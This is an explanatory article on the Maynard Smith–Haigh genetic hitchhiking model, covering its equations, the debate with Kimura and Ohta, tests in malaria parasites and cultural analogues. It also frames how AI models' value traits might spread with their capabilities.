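# The Maynard Smith–Haigh hitchhiking model applied to AI values and AI markets

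## What is genetic hitchhiking, and why was a model of it needed?

Genetic hitchhiking occurs when a gene variant that does nothing for its carriers spreads because it sits on the same chromosome as a variant that natural selection favours. In *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene* (1974), John Maynard Smith and John Haigh calculated how far this effect reaches. The reach depends mainly on how often chromosomes exchange material and how fast selection spreads the favoured variant. The same calculation may apply to other things that spread as packages, such as artificial intelligence (AI) models. People adopt a model for what it can do and get its leanings and refusals too.

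### Two loci on one chromosome

A locus is a position on a chromosome, and alleles are the alternative versions of a gene that can occupy it. An allele is favoured if its carriers leave more offspring than non-carriers, and neutral if it doesn't affect the number of offspring. The selection coefficient, s, measures a favoured allele's advantage. If s = 0.1, carriers leave 10% more offspring per generation.

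A hypothetical population has 1,000 simple organisms, each with a single copy of one chromosome. At the first locus, every organism has allele b. At a second locus nearby, half have A and half have a, and both alleles are neutral. A mutation then turns one b into a favoured allele B, with a selective advantage of s = 0.1, on a chromosome that happens to carry a. B's starting share, p0, is one in a thousand. Most new mutations, even favoured ones, die out by chance within a few generations. If B survives, it needs a little over 70 generations to reach half the population and about as long again to displace nearly every b. These times are illustrative, calculated from the growth rate alone, and don't come from the 1974 paper. Geneticists call this spread from rarity to the whole population a selective sweep.

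Suppose first that chromosomes always pass intact from parent to offspring. Every copy of B then descends from the one original mutant and has allele a beside it. When B has taken over, A is gone, even though A never harmed its carriers.

Recombination changes the outcome because chromosomes can break and rejoin when two organisms mate, so an offspring can get the first locus from one parent and the second from the other. The recombination rate, r, is the chance per generation that this happens between two loci (Maynard Smith and Haigh write it as c). It is lower for loci that are closer together. In the example, a chromosome with B and a can recombine with one carrying b and A to give an offspring with B and A. Its descendants have the same advantage as other carriers of B, so A now spreads too. Recombination can preserve A only while plenty of b chromosomes remain to supply it, and a fast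 sweep leaves few generations for this to happen. The sweep therefore removes the most variation near the favoured locus, and how much survives depends on the ratio r/s.

The usual measure of variation is heterozygosity, H, the probability that two randomly drawn copies differ at a locus. With two alleles at frequencies x and 1 − x, H equals 2x(1 − x). In the example, H starts at 0.5. It falls to zero if A disappears, and to 0.18 if one in ten of the final B chromosomes has A.

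Populations also lose variation without selection. Some organisms leave more offspring than others by luck, so allele frequencies change at random until one allele has replaced the rest. This process, called genetic drift, is faster in small populations. After n generations of drift, the expected heterozygosity is H₀ × exp(−n/2Nₑ), where H₀ is the initial value and Nₑ is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised population that would drift at the same rate. Half the heterozygosity is lost in about 1.4 Nₑ generations, which Maynard Smith and Haigh round to N generations, where N is the population size.

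In many bacterial species, r is close to zero. The cells reproduce by dividing, so a daughter cell inherits the whole chromosome, and they seldom swap DNA. In *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome* (2008), a commentary on the 1974 paper, the evolutionary biologist Brian Charlesworth recounts that geneticists around 1951 saw neutral markers in laboratory cultures change frequency abruptly, because favourable mutations were spreading through the cultures and taking the markers along. They named this periodic selection. With no recombination between marker and mutation, the entire genome hitchhikes, however far a marker is from the mutation.

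Microbiologists now distinguish two ways a useful gene can spread in nature. Shapiro, Leducq and Mallet (2016), in *What Is Speciation?*, define a genome-wide sweep as one in which the cell line that first acquired the gene multiplies and replaces the others, reducing diversity across the whole genome. In a gene-specific sweep, the gene moves between cell lines faster than any one line expands, and the rest of the genome stays diverse. A low recombination rate should favour genome-wide sweeps, but the evidence is mixed. *Genome-wide sweeps create ecological units in the human gut microbiome* (2026) reports such sweeps in gut bacteria whose recombination rates differ about 400-fold, including one of the fastest recombiners in the sample. The paper infers that selection is often strong enough to outpace even frequent recombination. A review from the same year, *Rethinking evolutionary inference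 in metagenomic time series*, holds that gene-specific sweeps seem to be more common in nature, though the relative frequency of the two kinds is still debated.

### The puzzle of uniform variation

Maynard Smith and Haigh had a particular problem in view. By the early 1970s biologists could compare the enzymes of many individuals and count how often the same enzyme came in more than one version. The geneticist Richard Lewontin pointed out that the amount of this variation was surprisingly similar from one species to the next. (The 1974 paper thanks him "for provoking us into solving this problem".)

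The similarity was awkward for the neutral theory, which Motoo Kimura and others had put forward in the late 1960s. The theory, whose long quarrel with its critics Galtier (2024), in *Half a Century of Controversy*, recounts, holds that most variation at the molecular level is neutral and that drift governs its fate. Mutation adds variants, drift removes them, and heterozygosity settles at

H = 4Nₑu / (1 + 4Nₑu),

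where u is the rate of neutral mutation. Larger populations should therefore hold more variation. Maynard Smith and Haigh ran the formula backwards. If H lies between 0.1 and 0.5 in every species, then every species must have an effective population size between 0.028/u and 0.25/u, a ninefold range. They did not find it plausible that all the world's species fit inside such narrow limits.

Modern data show a wider gap. Buffalo (2021), in *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, compared 172 kinds of animal and found that their estimated population sizes span about 12 orders of magnitude, while their genetic diversity spans about three. Biologists call this mismatch Lewontin's paradox.

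Hitchhiking could explain why large populations have less neutral variation than drift alone predicts. Drift removes variation slowly in large populations, but if sweeps also remove it, they would do so at a rate that hardly depends on population size. Maynard Smith and Haigh described the idea as "a last ditch attempt to save the neutral mutation theory".

Maynard Smith and Haigh's estimate has two parts, the length of chromosome that one sweep strips of variation and the frequency of sweeps. The length is proportional to s and shrinks slowly with the logarithm of population size. For s = 0.1 in a population of a million, it is 0.48 map units, where a map unit is the distance over which recombination occurs 1% of the time. They had no direct count of sweeps, so they used J. B. S. Haldane's argument that replacing one allele with another requires some organisms to out-reproduce others. The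 ratio of the fittest organisms' reproduction to the average, called the substitutional load, therefore limits how many replacements a population can complete. They tried loads from 1.25 to 10. At 1.25, a population of a million completes one sweep somewhere in its genome every 65 generations.

Multiplying the two parts gives a half-life for a neutral polymorphism, that is, for a locus where two or more neutral alleles coexist. Some of their results, in generations:

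| Population size | Drift alone | Hitchhiking, weak selection (s = 0.01, load 1.25) | Hitchhiking, strong selection (s = 0.1, load 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 100 | 65,500 | 634 |
| 10,000 | about 10,000 | 229,000 | 2,220 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 491,000 | 4,750 |

The half-life rises in proportion to population size in the drift column, but only with the square of the logarithm of population size in the hitchhiking columns. This leads to the paper's best-known claim about repeated sweeps, that increasing the population from 10⁴ to 10⁸ lengthens the half-life 10,000-fold under drift but only about fourfold when hitchhiking is included.

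The fourfold figure holds only under strong selection, however. In a population of 10,000 with the weakest selection in the table, drift removes variation long before sweeps do, so the half-life is close to its value under drift alone. If the rates of loss from drift and sweeps are added, the half-life increases roughly 90-fold between populations of 10⁴ and 10⁸ with the weakest selection, and four- to fivefold with the strongest. These figures are calculated from the paper's formula and do not appear in the paper. Even a 90-fold increase is far smaller than the 10,000-fold increase in population size. Maynard Smith and Haigh claimed only partial success.

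### The dispute over repeated sweeps

Kimura and his colleague Tomoko Ohta objected the next year in *The effect of selected linked locus on heterozygosity of neutral alleles* (1975). They computed the heterozygosity at a neutral locus, summed over all generations until one allele took over, and checked the theory against random simulations. They found hitchhiking "generally unimportant" as a way of reducing variation. It becomes significant only where r is smaller than s, and they thought a favourable mutation was rather unlikely to arise so close to any given neutral locus.

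Haigh and Maynard Smith (1976), in *The hitch-hiking effect*, largely accepted the mathematics. They agreed that a single sweep has an appreciable effect only if r is of the same order as s or smaller, but they disputed the step from one sweep to many. In a large population, a neutral polymorphism can last for a number of generations comparable with the population size, so the effects of even rare sweeps add up. They acknowledged that "no-one has any idea of how often a favourable substitution occurs". Their conclusion rested on an assumed substitutional load of 1.25, which they considered small but which was enough to make hitchhiking more important than drift in populations of a million or more. They conceded that they were wrong if real loads were typically much lower.

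Ohta and Kimura's (1976) counter-reply, *Hitch-hiking effect*, disputed the assumption that a sweep begins with one new mutant. A very large population already contains many rare alleles at every locus. When the environment changes, selection will probably favour one of these old alleles, which recombination has long since spread over many different chromosomes, so no particular set of neighbouring alleles rises with it. They also doubted that favourable mutations arise at a constant rate whatever the population size. This matters for the fourfold figure, which follows from holding the load fixed across populations of all sizes. If the rate varies between species, the effect of hitchhiking will vary too, and hitchhiking can no longer explain why levels of genetic variation are similar across species.

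Later researchers have accepted that hitchhiking occurs but doubted that it solves the puzzle. Charlesworth credits the 1974 results as the basis of all subsequent work on the problem and calls the estimate for repeated sweeps "rather crude". By the time he wrote, studies of fruit flies had suggested that sweeps are common enough to lower variation noticeably, but he still thought they were unlikely to account for the enzyme pattern. He suspected that selection actively maintains many of the enzyme variants, which would mean they are not neutral. Buffalo reached a similar result by calculation. Even when he assigned every species the strong selection measured in fruit flies, he predicted far more diversity than actually exists in species with between 10⁴ and 10⁷ individuals. Charlesworth and Jensen (2022), in *How can we resolve Lewontin's Paradox?*, think that hitchhiking must contribute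 but that other causes are also needed, including past changes in population size from which many species may not have recovered.

It is well established that selection reduces neutral variation nearby in the genome. In *Ubiquitous impact of natural selection on nucleotide diversity*, Pedersen, Bergman and colleagues (2026) examined 178 primate species and found that diversity was on average 40% lower in the parts of the genome that recombine least than in those that recombine most. Hitchhiking reproduces this pattern in their simulations, but so does the steady removal of harmful mutations along with nearby variants, so the pattern alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

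The two camps agreed throughout about the single sweep, but disagreed about how often sweeps happen and whether they start from one chromosome or many. The single sweep is the relevant case for an AI model that displaces its rivals, and where the sweep starts will also matter.

### The vocabulary of AI models

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. In the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

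Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. The developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings that people or other models give to its attempts. This stage shapes much of the manner users notice in a model, including what it declines to do.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data. Developers use it during post-training, and other companies use it after release to fit a model to their own purposes. A system prompt is a block of instructions that a company places before each conversation, for instance to keep the model to questions about its products. It doesn't change the weights, and its influence ends when the company removes it.

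A model has open weights if its developer publishes its weights, a file of numbers, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and fine-tune it. Users of a closed model can only send requests to computers that the developer or its partners control. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually to give a small, cheap model some of the ability of a large one. It does not require the larger model's weights. A derivative model is a model made by further training, merging or compressing an existing one.

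A value trait is a measurable tendency in what a model favours, refuses or asserts on contested questions, as distinct from its capabilities. Two models may write code equally well but differ in whether they will criticise a particular government, or in how they answer when asked whether eating meat is wrong. If buyers choose between them on code alone, these value traits are neutral in the geneticist's sense, because they don't affect how fast either model spreads. Whichever model sells still carries its values with it, at least until someone retrains it. If one model wins on capability, do its values spread with it?

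## How does the model turn r/s into a prediction?

The hitchhiking model predicts how many of a sweep's final carriers have the neutral allele that happened to be on its founding chromosome. It expresses this as the retained share, h, which is 0 if linkage made no difference and 1 if every final carrier has the founder's neutral allele. Three equations are enough to calculate h from the ratio r/s and the starting share p0.

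### Three equations for two loci

Maynard Smith and Haigh begin with haploid organisms, which have a single copy of each chromosome. As in the earlier example, B has an advantage of s over b, and the founder of the sweep has the neutral allele a rather than the alternative, A. Let p be the frequency of B, Q the frequency of A among carriers of B, and R the frequency of A among carriers of b.

At the start, the only carrier of B has a, so Q = 0 and R = R0. By the end, every organism carries B, so the final value of Q, Q∞, is the frequency of A in the whole population. Q∞/R0 is the fraction of A's original frequency that survives the sweep, and h = 1 − Q∞/R0.

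The 1974 paper first follows these quantities from one generation to the next, by going through the ten possible types of mating. It then switches to differential equations, which give almost the same results when r and s are small. The frequency of B obeys

dp/dt = sp(1 − p).

While B is rare, it grows at rate s. Its growth slows as fewer carriers of b are left to displace. The odds p/(1 − p) grow exponentially at rate s throughout, which simplifies the later algebra.

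The frequency of A among carriers of B obeys

dQ/dt = r(1 − p)(R − Q).

The factor (1 − p) appears because B chromosomes as a group can gain A only by recombining with b chromosomes. A chromosome with B recombines with probability r, and its partner is a random member of the population. With probability p the partner also carries B, so the neutral allele moves from one B chromosome to another and Q stays the same on average. With probability 1 − p the partner carries b, and the new neutral allele is A with probability R instead of Q. As B rises from 1% to 99% of the population, the share of partners carrying b falls from 99% to 1%, and recombination can then do little to preserve A.

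The same reasoning applied to carriers of b gives

dR/dt = rp(Q − R).

Recombination also moves the founder's allele onto b chromosomes, so R falls as B becomes common. Subtracting this equation from the one for Q removes p altogether, because the factors (1 − p) and p add up to 1. The gap between the two groups therefore closes at rate r, however strong selection is:

Q − R = −R0 × exp(−rt).

### The formula in the 1974 paper

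Dividing the equation for Q by the equation for p replaces time with the frequency of B. The factor (1 − p) cancels, which leaves

dQ/dp = (r/s) × R0 × exp(−rt) / p.

Maynard Smith and Haigh then suppose that r is so small that exp(−rt) stays close to 1 during most of the sweep. Integrating from p0 to 1 gives their main result for a single sweep:

Q∞/R0 ≈ (r/s) × ln(1/p0).

The logarithm is there because B grows exponentially from a small starting share, p0, and needs roughly ln(1/p0)/s generations to become common. During that period, nearly every recombination partner carries b. Multiplying the number of generations by r therefore gives the expected number of times that a line of descent exchanges its neutral allele with a b chromosome. A larger s shortens the period. A smaller p0 lengthens it, but only slowly: the logarithm is 13.8 for a starting share of one in a million, three times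 its value for one in a hundred.

To test the formula, Maynard Smith and Haigh calculated the exact result generation by generation for 24 combinations of population size N, s and r, with p0 = 1/N. The formula is accurate as long as less than about a tenth of A's frequency survives. For N = 100, s = 0.01 and r = 0.0003, it gives a surviving fraction of 0.138, and the exact value is 0.128. For r = 0.0015, it gives 0.69, and the exact value is 0.48. At still larger r, the formula fails completely. With N = 10,000 and s = 0.02, the predicted fraction passes 1 at r of about 0.0022, which would mean that A became more common even though the sweep began beside its rival.

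The error arises because the formula treats every arrival of A on a B chromosome as permanent, when a later recombination can replace that A with a. If R stays at R0 but Q can grow large enough to matter, the equation becomes dQ/dp = (r/s)(R0 − Q)/p, and its solution is Q∞/R0 = 1 − p0^(r/s). For the case where the formula gave 0.69, this gives 0.50, which removes most of the error. The rest arises because R declines as the founder's allele spreads onto b chromosomes, so recombination with them brings in less A.

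### The full calculation of h

It is possible to integrate the equations without assuming that exp(−rt) stays near 1. The 1974 paper does not take this step, and the numerical checks below are not in it either. Write ρ for r/s and o for the starting odds, p0/(1 − p0). Since the odds of B at time t are x = o × exp(st), the factor exp(−rt) equals (x/o)^(−ρ), and the integral over time becomes an integral over the odds:

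h = 1 − Q∞/R0 = ρ × o^ρ × ∫ x^(−ρ)/(1 + x) dx, with x running from o to infinity.

For a small starting share and ρ below 1, this is very close to

h ≈ p0^ρ × Γ(1 + ρ) × Γ(1 − ρ).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. Barton (1998) derived this limit in *The effect of hitch-hiking on neutral genealogies*. He calculated the probability that the neutral allele beside a copy of B descends from the one beside the original mutant, which is h, and published the square of this expression. The product of the two gamma functions equals πρ/sin(πρ), which is 1.004 at ρ = 0.05 and 1.04 at ρ = 0.15, so for small ρ the retained share is close to p0^ρ.

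The table sets three ways of calculating Q∞/R0 beside the exact values from the 1974 paper.

| N | s | r | (r/s) ln(1/p0) | 1 − p0^ρ | 1 − h, full integral | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.138 | 0.129 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.691 | 0.499 | 0.481 | 0.482 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.691 | 0.499 | 0.481 | 0.495 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.691 | 0.499 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
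| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.499 | 0.497 | 0.513 |

For s = 0.01, the full integral is within 1% of the exact values. For s = 0.1, it is about 3% too low, because an advantage of 10% per generation equals a continuous rate of only 9.5%. The real sweep is therefore slightly slower than in the differential equations, which allows a little more recombination.

The simpler expression p0^ρ is the probability that a neutral allele found on a B chromosome at the end of the sweep stayed on B chromosomes throughout the sweep. In each generation, there is a chance r(1 − p) that the allele came from a carrier of b. Over the whole sweep these chances add up to ρ × ln(1/p0), so the probability that the allele never came from a carrier of b is exp(−ρ × ln(1/p0)), or p0^ρ. The full h is slightly higher because it includes alleles that moved from a B chromosome to a b chromosome and later returned.

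Geneticists say that a line of descent has escaped the sweep if it traces back to a b chromosome. Durrett and Schweinsberg, in *Approximating Selective Sweeps*, prove that in very large populations the probability of escape approaches 1 − exp(−a), where r is the recombination rate and a is r/s times the logarithm of the number of chromosomes. They point out that this differs from the common rule of thumb that hitchhiking is efficient when r is less than s and negligible when the two are about equal.

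The rule of thumb suggests strong hitchhiking when r is a tenth of s. The integral gives h = 0.64 for a starting share of one in a hundred, but only 0.26 for one in a million. Most of the founder's neutral alleles are retained only if r is less than about 0.7 × s/ln(1/p0), which is a twentieth of s for a starting share of one in a million. When r equals s, the integral simplifies to h = o × ln(1/p0), which is 0.007 for a starting share of one in a thousand.

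### Averages over founders

So far the founder has always had allele a. But a favourable mutation can arise on any chromosome, and it is more likely to arise beside the more common neutral allele. Let A have frequency x before the sweep. With probability 1 − x the founder has a, and A falls to (1 − h)x. With probability x the founder has A, and A rises to h + (1 − h)x. A's expected frequency after the sweep is therefore exactly x.

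A sweep makes the founder's neutral allele more common, whichever allele that is. The founder is random, so sweeps do not tend to favour one neutral allele over the other.

The sweep still reduces variation. If two chromosomes are drawn at random after the sweep, there is a probability h² that both carry neutral alleles descended from the founder's, and these must be identical. Otherwise the two alleles descend from different chromosomes in the original population, and they differ as often as alleles on two random chromosomes did before the sweep. Expected heterozygosity is therefore (1 − h²) times its former value. Durrett and Schweinsberg use the same relation and credit it to a 1992 paper by Stephan, Wiehe and Lenz.

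For example, with x = 0.2 and h = 0.5, A ends at 0.1 in four out of five sweeps and at 0.6 in the other. The average frequency is still 0.2, but expected heterozygosity drops by a quarter, from 0.32 to 0.24. Because h is squared, moderate hitchhiking removes much less variation than one might guess from the change in any single allele's frequency.

### The valley of lost variation

Every neutral locus on the chromosome goes through the same sweep, with the same s and p0, but r increases with distance from the favoured locus. Heterozygosity after the sweep is therefore zero at the favoured locus and rises towards its old level on both sides, forming a valley when plotted along the chromosome.

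The table gives the outcome at several distances for the hypothetical population of 1,000 organisms, calculated from the full integral. Here s = 0.1, the founder has a, and A and a were equally common before the sweep, so heterozygosity started at 0.5 everywhere.

| Distance in map units | r/s | h | Final frequency of A | Final heterozygosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
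| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The sweep removes half of the variation at a distance of 0.5 map units and almost none at 5 map units, even though r there is still only half of s.

Maynard Smith and Haigh plot such a valley for a population of a million and s = 0.01. The formula for h gives a loss of half the variation at 0.025 map units from the favoured locus, a twentieth of the distance in the example. Weaker selection cuts the distance to a tenth, and the smaller starting share halves it again by doubling the logarithm.

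*The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection* describes the valley, the loss of neutral variation around a single sweep, as temporary in large populations, because new mutations gradually restore the variation. Alleles that selection maintains recover instead by returning to their old frequencies, unless the sweep has eliminated one of them.

Most animals and plants are diploid, with two copies of each chromosome, so the depth of the valley also depends on the effect of a single copy of B. If two copies of B give an advantage of s and one copy gives half that, B spreads at rate s/2 while it is rare, and the 1974 formula becomes (2r/s) × ln(1/p0). With s = 0.1 and a starting share for B of one in a million, A falls to a tenth of its original frequency or less only where r is below 0.00036.

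A recessive B, which helps only organisms with two copies, has far less effect on its neighbours. While B is rare, few organisms have two copies, so it spreads extremely slowly and recombination has much longer to act. Maynard Smith and Haigh find that r would have to be below 10⁻⁸ to reduce A by the same amount.

The shape of the valley also provides a check on Maynard Smith and Haigh's estimate that a single sweep strips variation from 0.48 map units of chromosome when s = 0.1 and the population is a million. Adding up the lost fraction h² on both sides of the favoured locus, with h ≈ p0^(2r/s) for diploids, gives s/(2 ln(1/p0)), or 0.36 map units. Their estimate is a third larger because they replaced the curve with a straight line and applied a correction factor of about 2. This factor fails when the founder has the rarer neutral allele, because a sweep can then bring the two alleles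 closer to equal frequencies and raise heterozygosity at some distances. Using the smaller length would make each half-life they calculated for repeated sweeps a third longer, a small change compared with the other uncertainties in those estimates.

Malaria parasites are a natural test of the valley, because drugs select strongly on them and the history of treatment is well known. The *dhfr* gene gives resistance to pyrimethamine, and *pfcrt* to chloroquine. *A selective sweep driven by pyrimethamine treatment in Southeast Asian malaria parasites* (2003) reports that the width of the valley around *dhfr* agrees with predictions from independent measurements of recombination, mutation and selection. *Adaptive Copy Number Evolution in Malaria Parasites* gives the width of the *dhfr* valley on the Thai-Burmese border as 6 to 8 map units, and the width of the *pfcrt* valley as 11 to 16.

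*Selection strength and hitchhiking around two anti-malarial resistance genes* compares the same two genes in parasites from Thailand, where drug selection was strong, and Laos, where it was weak. The affected regions were smaller in Laos, as the ratio r/s predicts. But older, non-resistant versions of both genes were still present there, so unfinished sweeps may explain some of the difference.

### Chance in the early phase

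The differential equations treat B as if it grew smoothly from its first copy, but most favourable mutations die out early by chance. In a standard model, only a fraction of about 2s survive, or one in five at s = 0.1. The survivors tend to be those that multiplied unusually fast at the start, so a successful sweep gets through its early phase sooner than the equations imply, and recombination has less time to act. Maynard Smith and Haigh wrote that their equations underestimate the fall in A, "but probably only by a very small amount".

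Barton calculated that while a favoured allele that is going to succeed is still rare, its expected frequency is 1/(2s) times what the smooth equations predict. This factor is 5 at s = 0.1 and 50 at s = 0.01. In the population of 1,000 organisms, his formula raises h at a distance of one map unit from 0.51 to about 0.57.

*An Approximate Sampling Formula Under Genetic Hitchhiking* (Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger, 2006) shows why the early phase matters so much. It divides a sweep into a slow rise from one copy to a small fixed frequency, a quick climb through intermediate frequencies, and a slow disappearance of the last b chromosomes. The rise and the disappearance each take about ln(Ms)/s generations, where M is the number of chromosomes in the population, and the climb takes about 1/s. For a million chromosomes and s = 0.01, that is roughly 920 generations at each end and 100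 in the middle. Few lines of descent recombine during the climb because it is so short, and recombination during the disappearance has little effect because almost every partner already carries B. Recombination therefore matters most during the early rise, when B is rare and chance has the most influence.

Durrett and Schweinsberg compared the smooth equations with simulations in which organisms die and reproduce at random, one at a time. With 20,000 chromosomes, s = 0.1 and r = 0.001064, a line of descent has a 10% chance of escaping the sweep under the smooth equations and an 8.2% chance in the simulations. Across ten combinations of population size, selection and recombination, the smooth equations overestimate the chance of escape by 18% to 47%. The error is in the direction Maynard Smith and Haigh predicted, but larger than they expected.

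The formula 1 − h² for heterozygosity has another weakness when a sweep starts from one copy. It assumes that neutral alleles not descended from the founder's all trace back to different chromosomes. But if a B chromosome picks up A very early, when there are few B chromosomes, its descendants can make up a sizeable part of the final population. Two of those descendants have identical neutral alleles, even though neither came from the founder. In Durrett and Schweinsberg's case with a 10% chance of escape, 1 − h² predicts that 19% of heterozygosity survives, while the simulations give 12%. With a predicted 40% chance of escape, the formula gives 64% and the simulations give 46%.

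A more careful calculation with the smooth equations follows pairs of chromosomes backwards in time and allows for common ancestors at any point during the sweep. It comes within 2.2% of the simulated heterozygosity. Durrett and Schweinsberg attribute this accuracy to luck. The smooth equations overestimate the chance that both members of a pair escape separately, but in nearly every case they underestimate the chance that exactly one escapes, and the two errors largely cancel.

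In Barton's simulations, early recombination creates families of neutral alleles, each descended from one recombinant. One run, with s = 0.1 and r = 0.01, produced 192 copies of B after 50 generations. Of their neutral alleles, 152 descended from the founder's, 23 from a single early recombinant, and most of the rest from three smaller families. Barton then simulated 100 complete sweeps in a population of a million and measured how often two final copies shared an ancestor from the sweep. The average was 9%, close to the 9.9% his theory predicted, but the standard deviation was 4.5 percentage points. Formulas for the loss of variation give the average over many possible sweeps, and a single sweep can differ considerably from that average.

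In the simplest description of a sample taken after a sweep, which Etheridge and colleagues trace to Maynard Smith and Haigh, each sampled chromosome independently either keeps the founder's neutral allele or has one from an ancestor of its own. Etheridge and colleagues improve on this by allowing one additional family, descended from an early recombinant. The simple description approaches exactness only slowly as the population size N grows. *Recent Progress in Coalescent Theory* (Berestycki, 2009) gives an upper bound on its error that shrinks in proportion to 1/ln N and comments that this is not very small in practice. For a population of a million, 1/ln N is still 0.07.

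*An accurate model for genetic hitch-hiking* (Eriksson, Fernström and colleagues, 2007) replaces the logistic curve with a single curve that averages over the random growth of successful sweeps and rises faster at first. This model closely matches simulations when Ns is above about 10, so it works for much weaker selection than the logistic curve does. *How Good Are Predictions of the Effects of Selective Sweeps on Levels of Neutral Diversity?* (Charlesworth, 2020) tests the assumption that all lines of descent that do not escape meet at the very start of the sweep, and finds that it can fail.

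The correction for a lucky start applies to sweeps that begin from one copy or a few. In Barton's account, B grows almost deterministically once it has more than about 2/s copies, which is 20 copies at s = 0.1. If a favoured variant already has thousands of carriers when it starts to spread, the smooth equations describe its growth well. Early recombinants also cannot found large families in this case, because each starts as a tiny fraction of the carriers. If all the initial carriers also have the same neutral allele, h and 1 − h² can be used without these corrections.

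Recombination also has to happen often enough during a sweep for its average rate to predict the loss of variation. *Beyond recombination* models diploid organisms that mostly reproduce asexually, with rare generations in which the whole population reproduces sexually. If several of these generations occur during a sweep, the prediction holds. If they are rarer, two species with the same average recombination rate and the same s can lose different amounts of variation, and a sweep can affect the entire genome instead of only the region around one locus.

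## Has hitchhiking been modelled for things that are not genes?

Languages, pottery styles and customs sometimes spread across continents without being better than the ones they replace. Researchers who study cultural change have suggested that some of these traits hitchhike on useful technologies, and have built models to test this. Culture has no chromosome, so each model needs assumptions about what keeps a useful trait and a neutral one together, and what separates them.

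### Farming and language

Ackland, Signitzer and colleagues (2007), in *Cultural hitchhiking on the wave of advance of beneficial technologies*, modelled the spread of farming from the Middle East into Europe. Farming advanced at about 1 km a year. Earlier researchers had described this advance with an equation that R. A. Fisher published in 1937 for the spread of a favourable gene across a territory. As a growing population fills the land, some of its members move on, so the front travels at a speed of 2√(D/τ), where D measures how far people move and τ is the time a small population takes to grow 2.7-fold. The farmers' language and genes advance with them, whether or not these traits are beneficial themselves.

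The model has three populations: the original farmers, the hunter-gatherers already on the land, and converts, who are hunter-gatherers who have taken up farming but kept their own language. Conversion separates the technology from the language, much as recombination separates two genes. Cohen and Ackland (2012) restate and analyse the equations in *Boundaries between Ancient Cultures*. Hunter-gatherers convert at a rate γ, in proportion to the number of people around them who farm. Where farmers and converts live side by side, members of the smaller group also adopt the culture of the larger one, at a rate λ.

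The resemblance to the 1974 model is exact in one simple case. Let Q be the share of converts among all who farm, and n the density of hunter-gatherers relative to the most the land can support. If one ignores movement and assimilation, and gives farmers and converts the same growth rate, the equations reduce to

dQ/dt = γn(1 − Q).

This is Maynard Smith and Haigh's equation for Q, with γ in place of r and n in place of (1 − p). R equals 1 because every hunter-gatherer starts with the local language. Conversion requires hunter-gatherers, just as recombination requires b chromosomes. If hunter-gatherers stay numerous until farmers fill the land, the retained share of the farmers' language is p0^(γτ), where p0 is the farmers' initial density as a fraction of the maximum. The growth rate 1/τ takes the place of s.

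One set of Cohen and Ackland's simulations uses γ = 0.0008 and τ = 18.3, so the ratio of conversion to growth is about 0.015. If farmers start at 1% of their maximum density, the retained share is 0.93. Their paper contains neither this figure nor the reduced equation.

At the edge of the wave, however, farmers keep meeting new hunter-gatherers, so conversion continues as long as the wave travels. Cohen and Ackland show that the ratio of converts to farmers there initially grows as exp(γt) − 1. If this growth continued uninterrupted, there would be as many converts as farmers after about 870 time units at the same settings. It usually stops because the hunter-gatherers disappear. Where farming supports far more people than hunting, farmers crowd out the hunter-gatherers before many can convert, and then assimilate the few who do.

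Farming has less of an advantage on poor land, so the farmers spread more slowly there. This gives hunter-gatherers time to adopt it, and their population grows until it can resist further encroachment. Farming then continues to spread without the farmers' language. Ackland and colleagues call the result a cultural boundary, with different cultures but equivalent technology on either side. In their simulation of Europe, the boundary runs from southwest to northeast.

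Genes continue to cross the boundary after the language has stopped, because people who join the farmers' culture may give up their language but still carry their genes. Cohen and Ackland also find that the boundary is permanent only if a strip of poor land holds it in place. On a uniform island, the larger culture slowly absorbs the smaller. They offer the model as a null hypothesis with as few assumptions as possible, and they report that the simulated wave does not run far enough ahead along the Rhine and Danube and misses the early settlement of islands and coasts.

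### Copying traits as a package

In the farming model, language stays with farming mainly because farmers pass both to their children. Yeh, Fogarty and Kandler (2019), in *Cultural linkage*, simulated 1,000 people who copy one another directly. Each person has five traits, and each trait has four variants. Any two of a person's traits may be linked. A link represents anything that causes people to learn two traits together, such as a teacher who always demonstrates one after the other.

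In each timestep, everyone chooses a partner to learn from and picks one trait at random. The partner demonstrates that trait and all others linked to it, directly or through other traits. The learner has a 99% chance of copying each variant in this package and copies each link with probability 1 − b, where b is the rate at which links break. New links then form between unlinked traits at rate a. Each trait also has a 1% chance of switching to another variant at random, called innovation.

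To test for hitchhiking, Yeh and colleagues made the first trait useful and left the second neutral. Learners prefer partners with higher payoffs, but they can't see which trait is responsible. After 5,000 timesteps of unbiased copying, one person receives the best variant of the first trait and everyone else the worst, which pays a tenth as much. This innovator also has the rarest variant of the second trait. The simulation then continues for 2,000 timesteps. They ran the simulation 700 times for each combination of settings.

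The useful variant typically reached about 90% of the population. When links were common, the neutral variant that began beside it held a majority at the end of the sweep in a large proportion of runs. Links helped by keeping the two variants together and by making the useful variant spread faster, because larger packages contain it more often.

Two features of these settings affect hitchhiking in opposite directions, although the paper does not discuss them in these terms. The tenfold payoff helps hitchhiking by making selection extremely strong. While the best variant is rare, about ten people choose each of its carriers as a partner in every timestep, so the package has little time to break up. Innovation hinders hitchhiking by giving the best variant to about three more people per timestep at the start, most of whom have a different variant of the second trait. The sweep therefore has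 several founders, the situation that Ohta and Kimura raised against the 1974 model. The neutral variant's majorities are more impressive given these extra founders, but they do not show how the variant would do under weak selection.

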